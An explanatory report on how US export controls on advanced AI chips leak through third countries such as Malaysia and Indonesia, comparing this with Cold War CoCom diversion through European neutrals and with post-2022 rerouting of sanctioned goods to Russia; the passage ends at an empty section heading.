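# Countries between the United States and China, and the leakage of controlled AI chips

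## What the chip controls restrict and how a third country can weaken them

In late 2025 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte Technology shipped a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. The company says the shipment was legal and had all the required export permits (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). About a year later Bloomberg reported that the rack was in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte traced the serial numbers and said it did not know how the equipment had got there (The Straits Times, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*).

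The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Most other countries trade with both powers, and Chinese firms can get chips, or the use of chips, through them. Whether a sale or rental breaks American law depends on the chip, the country and the owner of the buying firm. It also depends on the date, because several of the rules changed between 2022 and 2026.

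### The chips and the case for restricting them

An AI chip is a processor that multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to running totals, performing a huge number of these operations in parallel. Training and running neural networks, the programs behind current AI models, both consist mostly of this operation. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known chips. Factories in Taiwan make them, and firms such as Gigabyte build them into servers. Developers of large models connect thousands of the chips together.

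The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, justifies the restrictions on military grounds. In its October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS had already cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to defence use, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). If civilian technology flows to the army, a seller cannot rule out military use by selling only to civilian customers. The controls therefore depend mainly on how powerful the chip is and where the buyer comes from, and much less on the buyer's line of business.

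A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the 2022 controls would leave a gap for foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that one country imposes alone. When others asked for more notice, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Third countries matter to both exchanges because, if one keeps supplying China, American firms can lose sales while China still gets the goods.

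### How a licence works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on goods with both civil and military uses, require sellers to apply to BIS for a licence but do not ban chip sales outright. The licence requirement covers three kinds of movement. An export goes from the United States to a foreign country. A re-export goes from one foreign country to another, such as a rack sent from Malaysia to Shanghai. A transfer within a country changes the user or use of goods that stay in one foreign country, such as a rack that one Malaysian firm hands to another.

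BIS decides licence applications under a stated policy. If the policy is a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. A presumption of denial means that the applicant has to justify the licence, and will usually fail. In 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and for firms based in them. Most other destinations that needed a licence got a presumption of approval. BIS can change the policy without removing the licence requirement. In January 2026 it moved sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

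Several of the controls apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use, which the EAR defines to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A reseller who hides the true destination breaks the law, but a manufacturer that sold to that reseller in good faith may not have broken it, which is why Gigabyte stresses that its customers sign written promises against diversion.

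### Why American law follows a chip made in Taiwan

A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Singaporean buyer without ever touching American soil. The United States reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign-made goods as subject to the EAR because of how their makers produced them. There are several versions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lays each of them out as a chain of conditions:

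1. The maker used American technology or software, or a plant (or a major component of one) that is itself the product of such technology.
2. The resulting item falls in a controlled category, which for present purposes means a chip or server above a set performance level.
3. The item is going to a listed country or to a listed kind of customer.

Leading chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so advanced chips usually meet the first condition. In 2023, BIS told factories to treat an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign if the customer was Chinese-owned or was in a country where exports required a licence.

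Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its destination. The 2023 version of this rule did not require one for a Taiwanese-made chip bound for an ordinary Singaporean user. It did require one once somebody arranged to send the chip on to China, or if a firm with a Chinese parent took part in the deal as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user. So a chip can go through several lawful sales before the last one triggers the American licence requirement.

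Singapore and Malaysia do not have to enforce these controls. American law puts duties on people and companies, and Washington can fine those within its reach, refuse them licences, or put them on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may not receive specified American goods without a licence. American officials cannot search a Malaysian warehouse without Malaysia's consent, or order Malaysian customs officers to hold a container. A shipment may therefore break American law without breaking any local law. According to The Rakyat Post, Malaysia's government admitted in November 2026 that it had no specific laws against the physical re-export of chips, though its ministers promised to cooperate.

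The United States can press the government concerned. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But if using American inputs brings American legal obligations, foreign manufacturers have a reason to design those inputs out, a concern companies raised with BIS after the 2022 rule.

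### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number that separates an AI chip from the processor in a laptop. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts one multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The results for all the processing units on the chip are added together.

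Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros, which the BIS formula excludes. That rating counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so MacTOPS is about 494.5 and the chip's score is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits, the chip does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the score stays the same.

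The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the top category if its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the relevant silicon in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. The density test replaced an earlier one based on how fast chips exchange data with one another, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explained. Without the density test, a designer could stay under 4,800 by making smaller chips, and the buyer could make up the lost performance by buying more of them.

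### Country groups and the headquarters rule

The 2022 controls covered China and Macau. Over the following year, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS saw Chinese entities obtain restricted items through third countries, so it extended the controls to more countries. It used existing country lists to do this. Country Group D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under an American arms embargo, which are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. From November 2023, sending an advanced chip to any country in these groups required a licence unless the country was also on one of two lists of favoured partners, A:5 and A:6. Mondaq's *Higher Fences* put the number of countries at 43. They included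 Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The D groups were a poor fit for BIS's aim of stopping diversion. Officials had drawn them up with weapons in mind, and Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of those three groups. Until November 2026, a chip sent to an ordinary buyer in any of the four countries needed no licence on account of its destination, except under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide three-tier scheme that BIS never enforced. In November 2026, BIS named all four, along with Brazil, as places with a heightened risk of diversion.

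A second change in the 2023 rule, known as the headquarters rule, was based on the buyer's ownership. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does, even if the firm's own office is in London, Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur. BIS said that Chinese companies could otherwise set up data centres abroad and go on training AI models there.

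The Diffusion Rule moved the older requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the EAR, as part of its new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new obligations, and exporters began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed along with them. According to Quartz (2026), the practical question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia could buy high-end processors.

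The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the requirement had applied since 17 November 2023 and still did, because it predated the rule that BIS had declined to enforce. The guidance allowed genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to keep using chips they already had until further notice. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described the guidance as closing an ambiguity. That seems fair, because a seller could honestly have been unsure of the law for about a year, even though on BIS's reading it never changed.

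### Three channels

Controlled computing power reaches Chinese users through third countries in three ways, and American law has treated them very differently.

Physical diversion means shipping the chips themselves to China without a licence, usually after a lawful sale to a buyer elsewhere. This has been unlawful since the October 2022 controls took effect, whatever the law of the country in between. C4ADS, an American research organisation that works from trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, and valued them at about $13.4 million (C4ADS 2026). This is far less than the $100 million that a single operator in Indonesia paid for one batch of servers, but it covers only traced shipments, so it is a minimum and a poor guide to the total.

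When a Chinese company buys chips through an offshore subsidiary, the chips stay outside China. The 2022 controls did not cover such a sale in a country like Malaysia. Since 17 November 2023 it has needed a licence, which BIS refuses by default. The doubtful period from May 2025 to May 2026 matters most for these sales, because a seller accused of breaking the headquarters rule in those months may claim to have been confused about it.

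In rental, or remote access, a non-Chinese company buys the chips, installs them in its own data centre and sells the use of them over a network, so no hardware passes to a Chinese owner. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 server racks with 2,304 Blackwell chips for about $100 million after a customer had been found. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* identified the user as a Chinese start-up. Such rental was generally lawful until November 2026. BIS had advised that the service falls outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

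BIS had already warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for military-intelligence or mass-destruction uses, which the EAR forbid separately, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also maintains that the headquarters rule already covered chips bought for a data centre where a Chinese company takes more than half of the computing power. WilmerHale cites that position from the November 2026 rule, and it is hard to reconcile with the older advice. Since 19 November 2026, a licence has been required for chips in any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 750 H100s.

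The main American measures, in order:

- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced chips, and computers containing them, bound for China and Macau.
- October 2023 (in force 17 November): BIS introduces the TPP thresholds, widens the licence requirement to 43 countries and creates the headquarters rule.
- April 2024: with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), BIS corrects the 2023 rule and separates exempt sales that need advance notice from those that do not.
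- December 2024: BIS adds new foreign direct product rules and new Entity List names in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2025: chip factories and packaging firms get new checks to make on customers, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
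- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and issues its warning about training models for Chinese firms.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more, as described in Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).
- November 2025: BIS suspends that extension until 9 November 2026.
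- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for some chip sales to China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- May 2026: BIS restates the headquarters rule.
- November 2026 (in force on the 19th): BIS restricts remote access, requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, as set out in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

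### Swing states, hedging and connector countries

Writers on the countries in between use three overlapping but distinct terms. One is "swing state", which comes from American elections. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) applies it in technology to a middle power that has real technical and political capacity and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing, but cannot impose rules on the whole system. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, and the paper mostly discusses their influence over how the world governs AI, through audits, certificates and shared standards.

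Leverage over chip controls is cruder. A government can choose whether to inspect cargo and whether to ask data centres who their customers are. For this purpose, a swing state is any country that keeps close ties with both blocs and whose choices can change how well one bloc's policy works. It can have little or no research base if it has a busy port or cheap electricity.

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three camps in the American debate over how to treat such countries. Advocates of control would keep the best chips within a small club of allies, while advocates of diffusion would sell widely before Chinese suppliers can establish themselves. A third camp would trade access for concessions. The best policy depends largely on whether China can supply the buyers that the United States turns away. Winter-Levy judged at the end of 2024 that China could not make enough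 leading-edge chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many, but warned that this might not last.

A government hedges when it keeps economic or security ties with both rivals so that it depends on neither. Tran, drawing on earlier work in international relations, treats hedging as insurance. A country cannot easily recover the costs of joining one side's technological system, so it makes sense to delay committing, even at some expense. South Korea, an American ally, sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. It negotiated American waivers so that Samsung and SK Hynix could keep supplying US equipment to their Chinese plants, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers.

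Middle powers can balance between the United States and China only as far as the two allow. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects this to be easiest when both treat AI as something to sell. If they come to treat it as a weapon, Leicht argues, a middle power has to choose a patron and prove that it can police leaks.

In trade economics, a "connector country" is one whose trade with both blocs grows as the blocs trade less with each other directly. The term describes a pattern of trade, whatever the motive and whether or not the trade is legal. A manufacturer that moves its assembly line from China to Vietnam and a smuggler who routes goods through Vietnam both help to make it a connector. Rising chip imports in such a country are therefore a reason to look closer, but they don't prove diversion by themselves.

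Governments hedge between the United States and China for different reasons than firms divert chips, so chips do not necessarily leak where governments hedge. A reseller weighs the price a Chinese buyer will pay against the chance of getting caught, and may work in a country whose government would gladly stop the trade if it had the law or the inspectors. A government can also seek closer ties with Beijing and still guard its American chips closely, because it wants more of them. If hedging does contribute to leakage, it would do so by weakening enforcement, since a government that fears offending China may be slow to pass a re-export law or reluctant to prosecute under it. This can be checked country by country by looking at what governments did once they learned of a diversion.

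## Neutral countries under the Cold War embargo

Between 1949 and 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Sweden, Austria, Switzerland and Finland were neutral and did not join. They bought advanced equipment from the West and traded with the East, so a controlled computer could enter one of them legally and then be shipped on to Moscow. During the 1980s the United States pressed them to prevent this, and all four agreed to at least some of its requests.

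Two panels of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and technology, studied the controls with access to classified intelligence. Their reports, *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) and *Finding Common Ground* (1991), reached similar conclusions: the European neutrals cooperated more than most other non-members, but Soviet buyers kept getting Western equipment.

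### What CoCom controlled

NATO planners relied on better weapons because they did not expect to match the Warsaw Pact in troops or tanks. This gave them a reason to keep the underlying technology, much of it civilian, away from Soviet industry. CoCom's members (by 1990 every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia) had no treaty, but they kept common lists of munitions, nuclear items and "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products with military applications. All members had to agree before an item went on a list and before anyone sold the most sensitive items to a listed country. Each government enforced the lists through its own licensing law and customs service.

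The United States went further than its partners by also controlling re-exports. According to the 1987 panel's chapter *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a foreign firm needed American permission to re-export American goods wherever a direct shipment from the United States would have needed a licence. Allied governments had accepted this after the war, when the United States was the only source of many advanced products and several of these governments depended on American aid. By the 1980s Canada, France, Japan, Britain and West Germany all objected to it, and three of the five had passed laws to protect their sovereignty from American controls. None of the five had similar re-export rules.

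A broker in a country outside CoCom could buy controlled goods and ship them east, or a manufacturer there could build them into a product and export that. If the country had no re-export controls, neither sale broke local law. Some non-members had also begun to make the kinds of goods CoCom controlled, and could sell them to Moscow without any Western export. In 1977, as the National Academies recorded, Congress had told the executive branch to consider a country's ability and willingness to control re-exports. From January 1985 the Pentagon reviewed licence applications for certain goods going to 15 non-communist destinations where it thought the risk of diversion was high.

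### Seven VAX computers

In November 1983, West German and Swedish authorities intercepted American VAX computers bound for the Soviet Union. Newspapers at the time described the cargo as missile-guidance equipment. The 1987 panel, in its chapter *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, instead attributed Soviet interest to the VAX's usefulness for designing microchips. That seems more likely, since the VAX was a general-purpose computer.

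1. Front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX machines, with related hardware and software, in the United States. The panel attributed the scheme to a West German businessman whom West Germany and the United States were still seeking in 1987.
2. The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation, apparently delivered the cargo to South Africa, which was outside CoCom, according to the New Zealand newspaper the Press in *Computer probe* (1983).
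3. A Swedish container ship, the Elgaren, carried some of the equipment to Hamburg, where it was due to stop for seven hours. The day before it arrived, American officials told their West German colleagues what was on board.
4. A Hamburg judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence. With the ship still in port, three appeal judges reversed the decision, as TIME reported in *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*. West German customs detained the equipment on 9 November, a date that the US Treasury Secretary confirmed when he thanked the West German finance minister (Regan's *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*, 1983).
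5. Swedish police and customs officers watched four more crates in the port of Helsingborg over a weekend. On Monday 21 November Sweden held the cargo back an hour before it was due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983), and then had to decide whether to return it to the United States.
6. Some of the equipment reached the Soviet Union all the same.

The Hamburg seizure depended on a tip-off and a quick appeal. The panel thought customs officers generally had little chance of spotting a diversion once goods had left the original shipper. There were too few inspectors for the volume of trade, and they were reluctant to open sealed cargo in transit without strong evidence. Sweden stopped the crates at Helsingborg even though it had no CoCom obligation to do so.

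The machines seized in West Germany ended up with the US Defense Department, which swapped them with the Air Force for an old IBM computer and used the IBM to track export licences. According to Tech Monitor, which took the story from the New York Times, a sign dedicated the computer centre to the KGB, "which funded this project".

Diversion through neutral countries continued. In July 1986 Austrian authorities seized a shipment of computers and related equipment worth tens of millions of dollars, which had come through Belgium to a Turkish buyer. Investigators believed it was meant for the Soviet Union and reported that some components had already arrived there.

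### Certificates, blacklists and easier licences

CoCom's routine safeguard was a pair of documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification. The buyer promised its own government that it would import the goods and not re-export them without permission. That government then issued an import certificate, which the seller used to support an application for an export licence. When the goods arrived, the buyer's government confirmed this with a delivery verification. An importing country that took part accepted responsibility for preventing re-export to the Soviet bloc. Because delivery verification proved only that the goods had arrived, the system also needed controls on later exports. Washington applied the system unevenly. It asked for import certificates from India and Hong Kong, accepted a signed statement from buyers in some other countries, and asked for no assurance from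 parts of Latin America.

American officials also put pressure on individual firms. The Commerce Department published a list of companies and people barred from buying American goods, and anyone who took part in an export deal with them risked penalties too. For a manufacturer that depended on American components, being listed could be worse than a fine. But a listed person could still buy through an unlisted company. TIME alleged that the businessman in the VAX case did this after he was listed in 1981, buying two VAX machines through a West German firm he controlled. BIS was still trying to close a similar gap in September 2025, when it extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

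In May 1985 the Commerce Department required foreign distributors of controlled goods to set up internal checks and open them to American inspectors. A year later, exporters who answered a survey for the 1987 panel had lost or removed 32 percent of their approved foreign distributors and customers. The cost of compliance, or a refusal to comply, accounted for 40 percent of those departures. Many of these distributors and customers kept buying under other licences, but some began looking for suppliers outside the United States.

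With governments, Washington used both threats and rewards. It denied or delayed export licences to gain leverage in negotiations, according to the National Academies. The reward came from section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act. As amended in 1985, it gave a country outside CoCom some of the easier licensing that members enjoyed if that country agreed to comparable controls. The United Arab Emirates' improved status in recent years rests on a similar exchange of controls for access. CoCom listed five things that it wanted from a cooperating country:

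- import certificates and delivery verification;
- control over re-exports of listed goods from CoCom countries;
- control over exports of the same kinds of goods made at home;
- help with checks on buyers before a licence and after shipment;
- cooperation on enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

### What the neutrals accepted and what they got

American officials granted the nine 5(k) benefits in stages, as a country put the five elements into practice. The 1991 National Academies panel thought that only a few had significant value for most countries outside CoCom. One was an enhanced distribution licence, which let exporters ship more advanced goods to approved foreign customers without a separate application for each sale. Two others were permission to re-export certain goods without asking Washington and a general licence for goods that CoCom members could sell to the East after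 merely notifying the committee. A fourth valuable benefit, for trade among CoCom members, was still in draft, and no outside country had it. The table gives the position on 1 December 1990, from the National Academies list of dates.

| Country | First benefit | Number of benefits | Those the panel thought valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 | Enhanced distribution licence, re-export permissions, broad general licence |
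| Finland | August 1987 | 8 | The same as Switzerland |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 | Permission to re-export less sensitive goods to China |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 | None |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 | None |

Switzerland and Finland received most of the available benefits. Sweden, which had helped to stop the VAX shipment, still had only minor benefits three years after receiving its first. Austria expected to catch up with Switzerland and Finland by the end of 1990.

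Austria had particular reason to be careful about its legal position, because it had accepted permanent neutrality on the Swiss model in 1955 as part of the deal that ended its occupation by the four wartime allies. Joining a Western embargo committee would have been hard to reconcile with that neutrality. Instead, Austria enforced the conditions that the country of origin had attached to particular goods. Austrian firms voluntarily agreed with their government to respect the terms of the foreign licence, and then needed an Austrian licence to export anything that had come in under an import certificate. The government could present this as keeping a promise to a supplier. In 1987 Austria still restricted exports of its own products only to prevent shortages or price swings, which left a gap in the third of CoCom's five elements.

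Swiss officials told the 1991 panel that neutrality kept them out of CoCom but did not stop them from running their own strict controls. They had processed 20,000 licence requests in 1989. When an export involved foreign goods or components, they gave copies of the Swiss licence, known as "Swiss blues", to any government that asked, most often the United States. These copies let Washington see where American goods were going, though Switzerland formally made its own decisions.

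The officials admitted that goods had been diverted through Switzerland in the past, but said they had since tightened controls and the risk was now fairly remote. This is weak evidence, because they were describing their own system. When the same panel visited Asia, it heard in each country that every other country in the region was diverting goods on a vast scale (National Academies).

### Did it work?

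The 1991 panel concluded that moral and economic pressure had succeeded with some non-members, notably the industrialised neutrals of Europe, but had worked less well elsewhere. Diversion through third countries as a whole continued through 1990, and by then diversion and legal purchases in such countries accounted for most successful Soviet acquisitions. The panel said diversion persisted because many governments lacked the staff and money for enforcement, their penalties were too small to deter anyone, and some did not see the Soviet Union as a threat. Illegal re-export could also be very profitable (National Academies).

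The design of the agreements caused some of the trouble. The 1987 panel warned in *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* that an agreement covering only American goods would lose American firms sales without stopping the leakage, because a Soviet buyer could get similar goods from another CoCom country or from the neutral's own factories. It also found that foreigners' compliance with American re-export rules was very poor. Other CoCom members gave the campaign limited help. They offered non-members no joint economic reward for cooperating, and some were reluctant to negotiate at all because they disliked the American rules.

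Controlled technology also leaked from CoCom member countries. In the best-known illegal sale of the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk of Norway supplied milling machines and numerical controls that the Soviet Union used to make quieter submarine propellers. The 1991 panel thought this was perhaps the most damaging such sale of the decade.

The Soviet Union still did not catch up. The 1987 panel put it 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology, and the 1991 panel found a similar gap. American officials estimated that the United States led in 13 of 20 militarily relevant fields in 1986 and in 15 in 1990. The 1987 panel believed that diversion would have been considerably worse without the tougher enforcement of the early 1980s. But it also blamed the Soviet system for much of the lag, and suggested that relying on outdated Western equipment might have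 prolonged the lag. Neither panel could separate the effect of the controls, let alone that of the agreements with the neutral countries, from these other causes.

### How far the precedent carries

CoCom's common list gave the United States an advantage that it lacks with AI chips. A Swiss or Swedish firm could not easily escape American rules by switching to a West German or Japanese supplier, because those suppliers' governments controlled much the same goods. West German customs officers at Hamburg could also enforce controls that their own government had helped to write. The chip controls rest mainly on American law, and several of the countries whose help Washington most needs have never agreed to a shared list.

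Most of the neutrals also lost little trade by cooperating. Fewer than 2,000 of Switzerland's 20,000 licence requests in 1989 concerned the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe. Soviet-bloc countries sold few goods that foreign buyers wanted, so they had little foreign currency to spend on imports. Finland was an exception, since the Soviet Union was one of its main trading partners, yet it cooperated as much as Switzerland did. Malaysia, whose largest trading partner is China, could lose much more trade by offending China than Switzerland could have lost by offending the Soviet bloc.

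The number of units leaked also matters more now than it did during the Cold War. The 1987 panel thought that losing a few units of most products would do little military harm, because Soviet factories struggled to copy what they bought. It made an exception for machines that make other goods. Chinese developers mainly want to use AI chips rather than copy them, and each additional batch adds computing power.

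The VAX buyers also had to get their machines into the Soviet Union, through ports where somebody could stop them. Companies already sold computer time over telephone lines in 1983, but nothing close to the computing power of the 2,304 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre that a Chinese start-up could use. Checking import certificates would not have revealed that arrangement, because the chips stayed in the country that imported them.

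## Chips rerouted to Russia after 2022

The National Academies panels had to judge Cold War diversion mostly from intelligence reports and the few shipments that customs officers caught. The evidence on Russia since 2022 is far better, because most countries publish monthly export figures by destination and researchers have also worked with Russian customs records of individual shipments. Nobody has published comparable data for AI chips bound for China. Russia is therefore the best available test of how much trade third countries can restore after an export control cuts it off.

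Rerouting matters more to a Chinese buyer of Nvidia hardware than to a Russian buyer of ball bearings. Russia could turn to Chinese factories for many of the goods that the West stopped selling, but China has no bigger supplier of advanced AI chips to turn to.

### The controls and the high-priority list

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Singapore and others restricted exports to Russia, but China, Turkey and India did not. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) counted 2,182 product groups that the EU's rules covered at least partly by December 2022. These products ranged from semiconductor media and aircraft parts to ski suits.

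Customs officers can't watch 2,182 product groups equally closely. BIS therefore worked with the EU, Japan and Britain on the Common High Priority List, which names 50 kinds of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, because Russian precision weapons need them and Russia makes hardly any. Lower tiers cover other electronics, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools.

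The list uses the six-digit codes of the international customs system, so anyone can look up the trade under each code. But the codes are broad. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers of every kind, so a rise in trade under it could come from AI processors or from chips for washing machines.

### Trade through Central Asia and the Caucasus

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between them with few checks. Exports to the region jumped in 2022. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argued that the increase was far too large for local demand to explain, but acknowledged that this evidence was circumstantial.

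Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov tested the suspicion with monthly EU and British exports from January 2017 to December 2023. Their method, triple differencing, works in three steps:

1. Measure how exports of a sanctioned product to the three countries changed after the sanctions began.
2. Subtract the change in exports of the same product to the rest of the world. This removes worldwide shortages and price rises.
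3. Subtract the corresponding difference for products without sanctions. This removes a general boom in, say, Kazakhstan.

The remaining rise for sanctioned goods was about 25 to 45 percent, depending on the type. Sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had followed similar trends before March 2022, so it is hard to attribute this rise to anything but the sanctions. New routes appeared within two to four months.

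Many of the goods apparently never reached the country on their export papers. Chupilkin and colleagues used mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. For the three countries, the two figures roughly matched from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and over $2 billion of trade went missing in both 2022 and 2023. For one group of engine parts, the ratio dropped from 95 percent to 17 percent. Europe's overland route to these countries crosses Russia, and the most likely explanation is that the goods stayed in Russia. They found no significant increase in missing goods when they ran the same test on the EU's trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union.

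Trade through this route was still small overall. Exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, Britain and the United States to the three countries rose by around $5 billion over the last ten months of 2022 and of 2023, compared with earlier years. That was less than 10 percent of the fall in direct EU and British exports of such goods to Russia. A few products were exceptions. Extra shipments of portable computers to the three countries more than made up for the lost direct sales to Russia.

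The additional Western exports that passed through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022 were equivalent to 8 to 11 percent of their GDP, which gave both governments a strong reason not to scrutinize the trade.

### What Russia replaced

Most of Russia's replacement supplies came by other routes. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records, with about 12 million entries for 2022 alone, that give the trademark on the goods. The trademark is needed because many Western-branded products are made in Chinese factories, so ordinary trade figures cannot show whether a Russian importer who used to buy American phones from a dealer in Ireland has switched to Huawei or is buying the same American phones from a dealer in Hong Kong.

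The economists compared the last ten months of 2021 with the same months of 2023. For dual-use goods, Western-brand goods sold through traders in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade, and neutral brands replaced another 23 percent, leaving well over half unreplaced. For industrial goods, neutral brands replaced 39 percent, and about 40 percent of the lost trade was not replaced. These figures are in dollars, and prices had risen, so the loss in physical goods was probably greater. The records do not properly cover goods entering from Russia's customs-union partners, but that route was too small to fill the gap.

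Russia's technology suppliers changed quickly, according to figures from Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, reported in bne IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*. The largest intermediaries were China, Turkey, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Serbia.

| Shipped from | Share in 2021 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries, directly | 50.9% | 5.7% |
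| China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% |

It is harder to say how much of this was Western equipment passing through. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) write in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a report from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, that Turkey, Hong Kong and the Emirates buy so many electronics for their own use and for ordinary trade that a rise in their imports proves little. The trade data they used also lacks figures for the Emirates.

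Chinese suppliers took over most of the goods on the high-priority list, but Hong Kong replaced the sanctioning countries in two important categories of integrated circuits, one of which covers processors and controllers. Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that Russia may still be getting mostly the same foreign chips, but through Hong Kong. If so, Russian buyers rerouted the goods that Chinese factories could not easily match, and advanced AI chips are an extreme case of such goods.

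Economists disagree about Russia's total imports of high-priority goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that these imports were less than half their pre-war value for an extended period. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a paper from the French institute CEPII, found that other suppliers had fully replaced 73 percent of high-priority products by 2023, and that Russia was spending more on such goods than before.

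The estimates differ partly because Emlinger and Lefebvre gave every product equal weight in the 73 percent, regardless of how much of it was traded. The two teams also used different records. KSE relied on other countries' reported sales to Russia, which leave out anything that disappeared on its way to Kyrgyzstan, while CEPII's data include Russia's own declarations, which are also incomplete. Neither difference seems large enough to turn a fall by half into an increase, but the size of the total loss remains uncertain.

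### What Russia paid

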